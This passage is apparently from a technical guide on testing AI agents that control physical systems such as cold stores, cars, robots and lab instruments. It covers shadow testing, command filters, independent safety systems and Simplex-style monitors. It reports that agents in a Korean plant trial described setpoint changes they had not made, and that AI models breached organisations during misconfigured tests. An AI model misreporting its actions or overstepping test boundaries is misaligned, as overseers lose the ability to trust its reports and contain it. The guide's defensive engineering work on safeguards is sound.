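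In the braking example, the simulated car would slow down when the agent output a braking command, and the simulated driver behind it would react. The result depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are, so the "safe kilometres" are partly simulated.

Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) describes a commercial version for developers' own test drives. If a safety driver brakes behind a traffic jam, developers can run a simulation from the recorded scene to estimate whether the car would have stopped by itself, which replaying the log cannot show. The company recommends checking the simulation on stretches where nobody intervened, since the simulated car should stay close to the real car's path there.

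Tesla told California's DMV that hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars were testing features in the background without operating the controls. Its letter, which covered the year to the start of December 2017, is quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International's *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* (2018). Tesla said it compared the features with its Autopilot driver assistance and with how people drove. It also said it had tested no vehicle in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year, and so had no disengagements to report. Electrek reported that Tesla gave a similar explanation in a later letter.

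Tesla had billions of miles of driving data, which is excellent for finding rare situations. But the total mileage doesn't show how often the features would have made a mistake, or what would have happened next.

### Estimating performance from another operator's records

Sometimes the operator happened to do what the agent would have done. The outcomes of those decisions are real evidence about the agent, and importance weighting is a way to use them. If $x_i$ is the situation at decision $i$, $a_i$ the action the operator took and $r_i$ a score for the outcome, the agent's estimated average score over $n$ decisions is

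$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the agent would take that action in that situation and $\mu$ the probability that the operator would. Actions that the agent favours more than the operator does count for more, and actions that the agent would never take count for nothing.

Suppose the agent would always choose 5.5 °C in 1,000 comparable situations, while staff chose 5.5 °C in 10% of them and 5 °C in the rest. The 100 decisions at 5.5 °C each get a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the other 900 get zero. If the air stayed within its band after 95 of those 100, the estimate is 95 × 10 / 1,000, or 95%.

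The estimate really rests on 100 decisions. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends calculating this effective sample size:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(100 \times 10)^2}{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

If staff had never chosen 5.5 °C, the 1,000 decisions would provide no evidence about the agent. The formula would still give a score of zero, which could be mistaken for a terrible result. *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that the records must contain every combination of situation and action that the agent would produce. A conventional controller that follows fixed rules always does the same thing in the same situation, so its records are often useless for scoring an agent this way.

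Sequences of decisions are much harder to evaluate because the weights multiply at each step. If the operator picks the agent's preferred action 10% of the time, only about one in 100,000 five-decision sequences will match the agent's choices throughout.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tried to evaluate a learned policy for prescribing drugs to stroke patients, using the records of 44,894 people. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the total, far below the commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight was nearly a quadrillion (10¹⁵), so a few unusual patients could dominate the result.

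Two problems remain even when there is enough overlap. Staff rarely know how likely they were to choose each setting, so *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) estimates these probabilities from the same records. The log may also omit the reasons for their choices. If staff chose 5.5 °C only when the store was nearly empty, and the log doesn't show how full it was, the 95% would overstate how well an agent would do by choosing 5.5 °C on a busy day.

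A team can deliberately create the missing overlap. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) studies adding a few active probes to existing records. In its driving study, which used a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, one kind of probe followed the recorded driver with 80% probability and otherwise picked a control at random. Doing that with a real car in traffic would be dangerous. The pharmacy, however, could toss a coin to choose between 5 and 5.5 °C if both are known to be safe. Half the decisions would then provide evidence about the agent without giving it any control.

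### Advisory mode

When staff can act on the agent's proposals, some of those proposals affect the real system. But staff choose which ones to carry out, so the results depend on their judgment as well as the agent's.

Teams often report the share of proposals that people accept, but this acceptance rate is a poor measure of the proposals' quality. In an earlier experiment cited by Westin and colleagues, air traffic controllers believed that a machine had produced solutions that were actually based on their own past performance, and they rejected 25% of them. In Westin and colleagues' own 2015 study, experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, yet two of six who answered a questionnaire agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. They had been told in the instructions that the advice would always resolve the conflict between the aircraft, so accepting it was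 not careless. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that people can accept or reject proposals for reasons unrelated to quality.

Familiarity is one such reason. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013) reports an experiment in which 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often and responded faster when it matched their own way of solving the problem. An agent that finds a better method could therefore get a lower acceptance rate than one that copies the staff's habits.

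*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives some signs that people rely on a system too much. They may accept its suggestions more often than it is right, or accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. If the cold-store agent makes 200 proposals, 180 of them good, and staff accept 196, they have accepted at least 16 of the 20 bad ones. If they accept 180, the rate matches the agent's accuracy, but they could still have accepted every bad proposal. The team therefore has to judge the proposals independently and count the bad ones that staff accepted.

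Most of the best figures on over-reliance come from radiology, where researchers can compare people's answers with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

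| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced people aren't always affected this much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. The study had only nine readers.

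Advice that is sometimes wrong can still help overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those averages, the advice would improve accuracy if it were right more than about a quarter of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points to wrong advice, the threshold would be about 42%. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and in a plant one bad proposal may ruin a whole batch while each good one saves only a little.

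Running a plant differs a lot from reading an X-ray, and an operator usually has more time and more instruments. A plant could measure the effect on its own staff in a training simulator, where wrong advice does no damage. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a suitable design. In a simulated control room for making formaldehyde, one group of participants received AI suggestions and the other had only the written procedures.

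One countermeasure is to have staff record their own choice before they see the agent's. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports that such measures are effective but that people find them unpleasant to use. The study tested a gentler approach with 32 professional pilots choosing alternative airports. One version of the system continuously marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, without recommending an airport. This version helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when the system also gave recommendations in an emergency. For the cold store, the agent could show that a delivery is due at ten and let the pharmacist draw the conclusion.

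CISA also warns that staff who rely on an AI can lose the skill to run the plant without it. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor. The pharmacy could withhold the AI's advice on some days, which would also give it new records of what staff do unaided.

### When to move on

A month of shadow data is usually more useful than a day, but the tenth month may add very little. One sign that the run is long enough is that disagreements stop revealing new kinds of problem. Suppose reviewers have sorted 60 disagreements into nine kinds, three of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next disagreement will be of a new kind is then 3 in 60, or 5%, according to a standard statistical estimate called Good–Turing. This estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a run in March is a poor guide to August. The team can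 wait for summer or restrict the first live test to the weather that occurred during the shadow run.

The agent should also have run unchanged for long enough that the log comes from the version the team plans to connect. If engineers corrected its instructions last week, most of the log comes from an earlier version.

The clearest sign that shadow testing has reached its limit is that the reviewers' remaining disagreements all depend on what would have happened if the agent's proposals had been carried out. More shadow data can't settle those disagreements. Advisory mode can settle some of them, as long as people still reject bad proposals. If staff have begun to accept everything, further acceptances provide almost no information, and the team should stop counting staff review as a barrier when it estimates the risk of a live test.

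## Limiting what the agent can do

Once an agent can move a real setpoint, steering wheel or robot arm, its mistakes affect the equipment, and its operating limits determine how large those mistakes can get. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience running language-model agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. They treat the agent as a fallible operator. Because the model may misread limits written into its instructions, they say the limits must be enforced by hardware, the control system or ordinary code that the agent can't alter. A command outside the limits should "fail closed", meaning that it is blocked before it reaches the equipment.

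Limits also affect how much testers can learn from a trial. An agent that may move a setpoint by only half a degree can't do much damage, but testers will see little of how well it can control the system.

### Setting limits for a plant

The pharmacy might choose the following limits for its cold store. The numbers are invented, but a team could derive its own in the same way.

| Limit | Value in the cold store | Where the value comes from |
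|---|---|---|
| Permitted commands | The temperature setpoint only | The test question needs no other command, so defrost settings and alarm thresholds stay out of reach |
| Value range | 4 to 6 °C | The air has to stay between 3 and 7 °C, and it swings about 1 °C either side of the setpoint |
| Step size | 0.5 °C | Staff can reverse a step of this size before the medicine warms noticeably |
| Waiting time between changes | 20 minutes | By then, the sensor shows most of the effect of the last change |
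| Hourly change | 1 °C | The compressor can follow this without running flat out |
| Cumulative change | 2 °C a day | Staff rarely move the setpoint further than this in a day |

Each limit catches errors the others miss. The waiting time prevents an agent from switching between 4 and 6 °C every few minutes and wearing out the compressor, which the value range would allow. In the earlier heater example, a 20-minute wait would have limited the agent to one notch instead of about twenty. The waiting time should therefore be based on the measured response of the equipment.

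The daily limit of 2 °C in the table is too low. To save money, the agent would cool the store to 4 °C overnight and let it rise to 6 °C during the expensive hours, which takes 4 °C of movement a day. The limit allows at most half of that, so the trial would understate the possible savings. A team can find such conflicts on paper by working through one ideal day under the proposed limits.

If the filter's cumulative limit counts movement in both directions, an agent that has used up its allowance can't undo its last change. The filter should therefore always accept a return to the safe baseline, which is 5 °C here.

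A value within its range can also be wrong for the moment. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) check each action that a language model proposes against the plant's interlocks (rules such as "no heating while the pump is off"), the operating range and the physics of the process. They tested this only in simulation, on a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. The cold store could manage with one interlock that stops the agent from raising the setpoint while the door is open.

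Other people and programs may be adjusting the same equipment as the agent. Du and colleagues recommend a lock that allows only its current holder to make changes. The lock should record its holder, expire safely if the holder crashes, and let an operator revoke it at any time. It works only if every route to the equipment enforces it, including the operators' screens and old scripts, because a lock inside the agent's own software can't stop a second program.

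Human commands should also take priority over the agent's. If a pharmacist changes the setpoint by hand, the filter should block the agent's commands until the pharmacist hands control back, or at least until the air has settled. Otherwise the agent could reverse the change five minutes later, in effect overruling the pharmacist.

### The Korean air-handling plant

Joo and Kim used limits of this kind in their live runs. Their command filter ran the same checks in the same order each time:

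1. Is this setpoint on the list for the run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed a setting recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's rules for automated changes, which cover absolute limits, step size, hourly and cumulative change, and waiting time?

If a command passed, the filter wrote the value to the plant and read it back. It recorded every command, including those it refused.

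The agent could change only one setpoint in each run. The researchers told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn this from refusals. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the test chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. The agent could set the humidity between 3% and 7%. In the other six, the goal was to warm the chamber to 0.6 °C above its average over the previous hour, give or take 0.3 °C. The agent could set the supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C.

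A run ended when the agent declared it had finished, time ran out, the filter rejected five commands in a row, or one of the plant's safety rules stopped it. The researchers' software then restored the original setpoint and checked that the plant had accepted it.

Twelve of the 14 runs succeeded. The dew point reached its band in all eight of its runs, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. The chamber temperature reached its band in four of six runs, after about an hour.

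The filter refused 25 of the 61 commands. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one exceeded the permitted step. Eleven of the fifteen were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance advises operators to adjust together with the supply air, so the agents were following reasonable engineering advice that fell outside the test.

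No person changed a setting during any of the runs, so the third check never had to block anything. The trial therefore provides no evidence about how well that check works.

The cumulative limit had a larger effect on the results. At 0.15 to 0.2 °C of warming per degree of setpoint, the full range of 6 °C could produce a rise of about 1 °C, but the filter allowed a total change of only 3 °C:

$$3\ ^\circ\text{C} \times (0.15\ \text{to}\ 0.2) = 0.45\ \text{to}\ 0.6\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

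The limit let the agent warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C, slightly less than its 0.6 °C target but enough to reach the lower part of the band. A better agent could not have warmed the chamber further. One run stopped after 41 minutes because the agent kept asking for more after reaching the limit. That run is some evidence of how the agent handles a refusal, but very little evidence of how well it controls temperature.

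In four runs, the chamber also warmed faster than expected. With a time constant of three hours, it should complete only about 28% of its eventual rise in the first hour, which after a 3 °C change would be less than 0.2 °C, but it warmed by at least 0.3 °C in about an hour. It may already have been warming by itself, or it may respond faster at first than a single time constant suggests. A few comparison runs with the setpoint held constant would help separate the agent's effect from the plant's drift.

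In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. Joo and Kim had two language models check the factual claims in each response against the evidence the agent had at that point. For GLM-5.2, the model used in most of the runs, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run had no support. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which took fresh readings in every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. Putting current readings into each prompt and asking again when the agent skipped a tool call seemed to help GLM-5.2, but Joo and Kim tried this in only two runs.

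### Scoring refused commands

A filter that reliably blocks harmful commands can make a bad agent look as safe as a good one. Suppose two agents each get 36 harmless commands through to a plant. One sent only those 36, while the other sent 61 and the filter blocked 25. The plant's temperature record could be identical for both, but the agents would behave very differently if the filter failed or someone widened the limits.

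For the risk estimate described earlier, the team has to base $p$, the chance of a dangerous action, on every command the agent requested. If it counts only executed commands, $p$ already includes the filter's effect, and multiplying by $q$ counts that effect twice.

The share of refused commands is not the right value for $p$ either. It was 41% in the Korean trial, mostly because the experiment withheld setpoints that an operator would normally use. A reviewer should work out what each refused command would have done, using a simulator where one is good enough. A request for colder chilled water might have been harmless, but a request to raise the cold store to 15 °C would have spoiled medicine, so the team should count it as a dangerous action even though the filter blocked it.

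When a command is refused, some agents try a different approach, and others repeat the same command until the run ends.

What the filter tells the agent affects what the team can learn from refused requests. If it answers "the maximum is 6 °C", the agent will probably ask for 6 °C next, and the team learns little about the agent's judgement. A refusal that doesn't state the limit reveals more, but the agent may spend much of a short trial guessing. The team could also state all the limits at the start, so that any request beyond them shows a failure to follow instructions. Any of these can work, but the team should use the same one throughout the trial so that the refusal counts are comparable.

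### Limits for vehicles

A road test usually takes place in a small part of the vehicle's operational design domain, such as a few streets in daylight and dry weather, and a regulator may restrict it further. Place, speed and weather can't be set separately, because the safe speed depends on how far the car can see and how well it can brake. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

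where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before it starts to brake and $a$ its deceleration. The speed limit for the test should keep $d$ shorter than the distance at which the car reliably detects a person.

Suppose that on a dry day the car detects pedestrians at 40 metres, starts to brake within one second and slows at 6 m/s². It can then drive at up to about 60 km/h. In rain, it might detect them only at 25 metres and slow at 4 m/s², which brings the limit down to just under 40 km/h. If the safety case relies on the safety driver to brake, and that person needs 2.5 seconds, the limit is about 42 km/h even on the dry day. (These values are illustrative, and a team would measure its own on a closed track.)

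Very low speeds are safer but less realistic. At 15 km/h, the top speed in the first road tests of *Sim2Real-AD*, the car in this example would stop in less than six metres. Other drivers would probably overtake it or follow impatiently, so its encounters with them would differ from those at normal speed.

A filter can refuse a new setpoint and leave a plant as it was, but a moving car needs a fallback it is allowed to use. If it reaches the edge of its permitted area or is caught in sudden rain, it might drive slowly to a parking place chosen in advance. The conditions for starting a trip should therefore be stricter than those for finishing one. For example, if heavy rain is outside the limits, the car shouldn't set off when heavy rain is forecast within the hour.

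Limits on how quickly an agent can change its control outputs need exceptions. Capping how quickly the steering angle can change may prevent a dangerous swerve, but a similar cap on brake pressure could cause a collision by delaying emergency braking.

### Limits for robots near people

The main reference for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robots installed for a particular job. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition, which did not cover robots that work alongside people. A separate specification covered those robots in 2016, and the 2025 edition includes most of it.

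The standard describes two ways to protect someone who shares the robot's space. One is to slow or stop the robot before it can touch the person. The other is to allow contact but limit its force.

The first method, speed and separation monitoring, requires a minimum distance that depends on the robot's speed. In the usual calculation, it is

$$S = v_h\left(T + \frac{v}{a}\right) + vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + C$$

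The first term is how far the person walks towards the robot, at speed $v_h$, while the robot reacts and brakes. The next two terms are how far the robot moves during its reaction time $T$ and while it brakes from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$. The last term, $C$, is a margin for errors in measuring the person's position.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. With those values, a robot moving at 1 m/s has to keep 1.48 metres away from a person, including 0.88 metres for the distance the person could walk before the robot stops. At 0.5 m/s, the robot has to keep 0.94 metres away. If the person comes within 0.49 metres, the robot may not move towards them at all.

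This rule can stop a robot from doing much work. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot that moved objects back and forth for 15,000 seconds near a person, whose movements came from recordings. Under the standard rule, the robot averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps. A controller that could swerve around the person completed 994, but it strayed far from its planned path, so in a real factory it might have hit a machine while avoiding the person. Parma and colleagues' other controller slows the robot along the planned path and limits how far it can stray. They report a mean path error 63% lower than for the swerving controller, and they also tried both controllers on a real robot arm.

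Completing more laps in the same time gives testers more evidence about a robot policy. But when the safety software redirects or slows the arm, it determines part of the movement. The log should therefore record both the policy's original command and the command the robot carried out.

The second method is power and force limiting. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how the maximum contact force becomes a speed limit. The part of the body that the robot hits acts roughly like a spring, and the energy of the impact must not compress it beyond the permitted force. Setting the two energies equal gives

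$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mu\, v_{\max}^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}\right)^{-1}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the permitted force, $k$ the stiffness of that part of the body, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With illustrative values of 100 newtons, 20,000 newtons per metre, 6 kg and 3 kg, the robot may move at 0.5 m/s. ISO has an annex on contact limits and another on checking that an installation meets them.

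To calculate a safe speed, the team must know what the robot will be holding. ISO applies its requirements to the whole application, including the workpiece, and contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large box of tissues. A conventional robot picks up the same part all day, but one that follows spoken instructions might pick up a box of tissues and then a pair of scissors, and a speed that is safe with the tissues may not be safe with the scissors. The test therefore needs a list of permitted objects as well as a speed limit.

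ISO's requirements apply only to workplaces that exclude the public, and they don't cover how robots on mobile platforms drive. A team testing a delivery robot in a hospital corridor can use the calculations, but it can't claim that meeting the standard makes the test safe.

### Agents that run instruments or write control code

Setting limits is harder when the agent writes a program, because someone has to work out what the program will do. Laboratories and control engineers have tried several arrangements, which differ most in how much one approval covers.

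*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that approves an agent's scripts one at a time. The agent writes code for a Duke University experiment that traps charged atoms and molecules. Before a script runs, the gate executes it on simulated hardware, lists every operation it would perform, and compares each voltage, frequency and pulse with the limits for that device. If they all pass, the gate issues a token that authorises one call with exactly that content. If the script uses a device without stated limits, the gate blocks it and refers it to a person.

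The gate checks only whether the script could damage the hardware, not whether the experiment makes sense. It also follows only one path through the script. The simulated light detector always counts zero photons, so an operation that runs only after a bright reading never appears in the list. The gate rejects scripts that obviously depend on a measurement in this way, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that less obvious ones could get past it.

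The gate keeps a record of the scripts it has approved. If an operator later tightens a limit, the old approvals remain valid until the operator cancels them, because repeating every simulation would slow down routine work. A team that copies the design could have the gate label each approval with the version of the limits in force at the time and automatically reject outdated approvals.

Some equipment is too dangerous for the agent to operate even within numerical limits. The gate denies every command to a device that releases oxygen into the apparatus, and the oven that supplies the atoms has no interface to the agent. Leaving out the interface is safer because it doesn't rely on the gate.

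At the Advanced Photon Source, Du and colleagues prefer to give the agent a few commands that each carry out several steps. For example, one command acquires an image at a given location, using tested code to move the motors, open the shutter and read the detector in the right order. They also recommend placing a gateway between the agent's computer and the instruments. By default, the gateway lets the agent only read values, and it allows writing only to the channels the task requires. Changes to the agent's own code cannot remove this restriction.

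One program sends the agent's changes through the same queue that runs the scans, so the agent can't move a motor during a scan. The queue can't stop a person from moving the motor by hand or a second program from bypassing the queue. The program also carries out each command without asking for approval, and relies on the agent's software to get human approval where it is needed. If a team switches to agent software that lacks this step, the instrument will move without review.

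*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes the broadest approval scheme, for an assistant that writes programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The assistant has four levels of access. At the first, it only gives advice, and at the second, it shows code on request. At the third, the engineer has to start compilation, which checks that the code is well formed. At the fourth, the engineer has to confirm that the code should go onto the PLC. Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated the assistant on one machine that sorts coloured metal discs and have not yet published a quantitative evaluation.

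After the engineer confirms, the program can run for months without further confirmation, while the agent at Duke needs authorisation for every call. The fact that a program compiles also doesn't show that it does the right thing. Kersting and Benndorf say that this takes tests with real hardware or an expert review. A sensible team would require one of them before the fourth level.

### Keeping the safety system independent

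A safety instrumented system has to work when everything else has failed, including the agent, its filter and the sensors they use. The standard for these systems in process plants is IEC 61511, published in Britain as BSI's *Functional safety* (2017). The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry guide to the standard, explains why engineers normally separate the safety system from the ordinary controls. Separation keeps one fault from disabling both, protects the safety system from unauthorised changes, and makes it easier to test. Engineers also change the ordinary controls far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing it.

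That last reason applies especially to an agent, because its model and instructions may change every few weeks. If the safety system depended on the agent in any way, engineers would have to reassess that system after each change.

The guide discusses whether a safety system should have separate sensors, logic, wiring and final control elements such as valves. Suppose a reactor has to shut down at 200 °C, but its temperature sensor has drifted and reads 15 °C too low. When the reactor reaches 200 °C, the agent sees 185 °C and keeps heating. A safety system that shares the sensor gets the same reading and won't act until the reactor reaches 215 °C. One with its own working sensor shuts the reactor down on time. The safety system also needs its own valve, because the agent's valve may be stuck.

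Many newer plants connect the two systems over a network, and engineers sometimes program both from the same computer. The guide accepts this if there are enough protections, but says the cybersecurity risk rises with the degree of integration. An agent under test should have no account on that computer. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, asks for independence between control and safety functions "wherever reasonably practicable", even for less critical protective systems. The cold store could have a separate thermostat that cuts power to the compressor at 2 °C, whatever the agent or the refrigeration controller is doing.

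Even an independent safety system will fail more often if it is needed more often. Suppose it fails 1% of the times the plant needs it. If that happens once every ten years, the system would fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years. If an agent pushes the plant to the shutdown point every month, the system would fail about once in eight years. The agent's operating limits should therefore end well short of that point, and the team should treat any shutdown the agent causes as a serious failure of the trial, even if the safety system worked perfectly.

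Unlike most safeguards, a separate sensor for the safety system barely reduces the test's realism, because the agent behaves the same way with or without it.

### Testing the boundary before the agent

The team should test the filter and the other limits before the agent sends its first command. Otherwise, the limits will go untested until the agent makes a mistake, when the equipment is already at risk. A well-behaved agent may never test them. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, the fixed limits had to block only three of the best model's proposals.

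According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Those were software tests, but a physical trial can fail the same way if the team bases its risk estimate on a boundary nobody has checked.

A person or a simple script can send the test commands, preferably to spare equipment on the same kind of connection. For the cold store, the list might begin like this:

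| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Request 6.0 °C, then 6.1 °C after the waiting time | The filter accepts the first and refuses the second |
| Request 55 instead of 5.5 | The filter refuses it |
| Send two valid commands in the same second | The filter accepts one at most |
| Use half the daily allowance, restart the filter, and continue | The filter still remembers the first half |
| Send a command just after a pharmacist has changed the setpoint | The pharmacist's value stays in force |
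| Send a command directly to the refrigeration controller | The controller rejects it because it did not come through the filter |
| Switch off the filter | No command gets through, and the setpoint returns to 5 °C |

Programmers could easily overlook the restart. A filter that keeps its running total only in memory would reset the agent's allowance after every crash. The test with the pharmacist is just as important, because the live trial may never trigger the rule it checks, as happened in Korea.

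Testers should also try to defeat the boundary. Wang and colleagues attacked their gate with 1,932 scripts and ran about 250 further tests on the surrounding system, using a second ion trap at the University of Maryland. Such tests can show where the protection ends and what to strengthen first, but they can't provide a failure rate for the risk estimate, because people chose the scripts to cause trouble and an agent at work would produce a different mix of scripts.

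The team needs to repeat these tests whenever someone changes the filter, the network or the agent's tools. A new tool could let the agent bypass the filter even if the filter hasn't changed.

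## Monitors that take control away from the agent

A command filter checks commands one at a time, so it can miss a series of acceptable commands that together cause harm, as happened in Alhazmi's simulated plant. A runtime monitor prevents such harm by tracking the state of the equipment itself and handing control to a fallback controller before the harm occurs.

### The Simplex architecture

Many such monitors follow a design called Simplex, which Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe as three interacting parts. The first is an untrusted controller that performs well but comes with no safety guarantee, which in a live test is the agent. The others are a simple fallback controller and a monitor that chooses between them. In its full form, the design repeats these steps many times a second:

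1. The sensors report the state of the equipment.
2. The agent proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to, and checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, the equipment carries out the agent's command. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
5. The agent gets control back once the equipment is well away from danger.

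A language model may send only one command an hour, so its monitor also has to check the state between commands. Someone could prop open the door of the pharmacy's cold store ten minutes after the agent sets a reasonable temperature.

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s to make it safer to try new software on running systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had improved a process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to modify the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

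Critical systems often ran identical software on several computers and followed the majority, which made upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Simplex instead allows the controllers' outputs to differ, as long as they all keep the plant within the same safety constraints.

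In the 1995 design, a new component first receives live data while the system monitors its output without using it, much as in shadow mode. Once the output has settled, the system switches to the new component, and can switch back if something goes wrong. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to insert bugs into the control software while it was running, and reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process used to make semiconductors.

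The monitor only has to check that the agent's command will leave the system in a state the simple controller can stabilise. There may be no way to check whether the command itself is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, contrasts this with sorting a list, where a program can check the answer before using it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

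Engineers then have to verify that faults in the agent can't corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite the faults the design allows for. They don't have to verify the agent itself, which makes the design attractive for neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. The paper is a research agenda, and under its proposal, those models would not control the equipment directly.

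### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of safe states, because in some safe states the fallback controller can no longer prevent later harm.

Suppose the compressor in the cold store needs eight minutes to stop the air from warming. If the air is at 7.5 °C and rising by 0.1 °C a minute, the medicine is still below its 8 °C limit, but the air will reach about 8.3 °C even if the fallback takes over immediately. At that rate, the monitor has to act by 7.2 °C. If an open door doubles the rate, it has to act by 6.4 °C. A fixed temperature alarm would be too late on some days or too early on others.

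Engineers can rarely calculate the exact boundary of the recoverable set, so they look for a simpler region inside it. The monitor will sometimes take control too late if this region is too large. A region that is too small makes the monitor take control from agents that were in no danger, so the team sees less of what those agents can do.

For a pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used a four-dimensional ellipsoid. Its dimensions are the angles of the pole and of the arm that carries it, and the speeds at which they change. If $x$ is the vector of these four numbers, the monitor calculates

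$$V(x) = x^{\mathsf T} P x$$

where $P$ is a matrix that the researchers chose to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. $V$ is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback takes over when $V$ reaches 1, and the agent resumes only when $V$ has fallen below 0.1. Without that gap, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, which can make a system unstable even if each controller works well alone.

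### When a car has to brake

For a car approaching an obstacle, the boundary is easy to calculate. If the fallback controller simply brakes in a straight line, the monitor has to switch when the gap falls to

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

which is the stopping distance used earlier to set speed limits, plus a safety margin $m$. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² and a margin of 1 metre, this gives

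$$d = 4.5 + 18.75 + 1 \approx 24.3 \text{ metres}$$

On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the distance is 33.6 metres. A monitor set for a dry road would act 9.4 metres too late. The car would still be moving at about 8 m/s, nearly 30 km/h, when it hit the obstacle.

This failure can happen even if the monitor and the fallback both work as designed. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, makes a similar point about physical faults, which can change how a system responds so that the original Simplex design no longer suits it. Worn brakes, for example, would have much the same effect as rain.

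If the team set the monitor for a wet road all year, it would take over 33.6 metres from the obstacle even on dry days. An agent that started braking at 30 metres would need only about 3.9 m/s² to stop a metre short on a dry road, but the monitor would already have taken control, so the trial would provide little evidence about how the agent brakes. The monitor could instead estimate the road's grip and adjust its takeover distance, but then its safety would depend on that estimate. For a first trial, it may be simplest to use the dry setting and drive only on dry roads.

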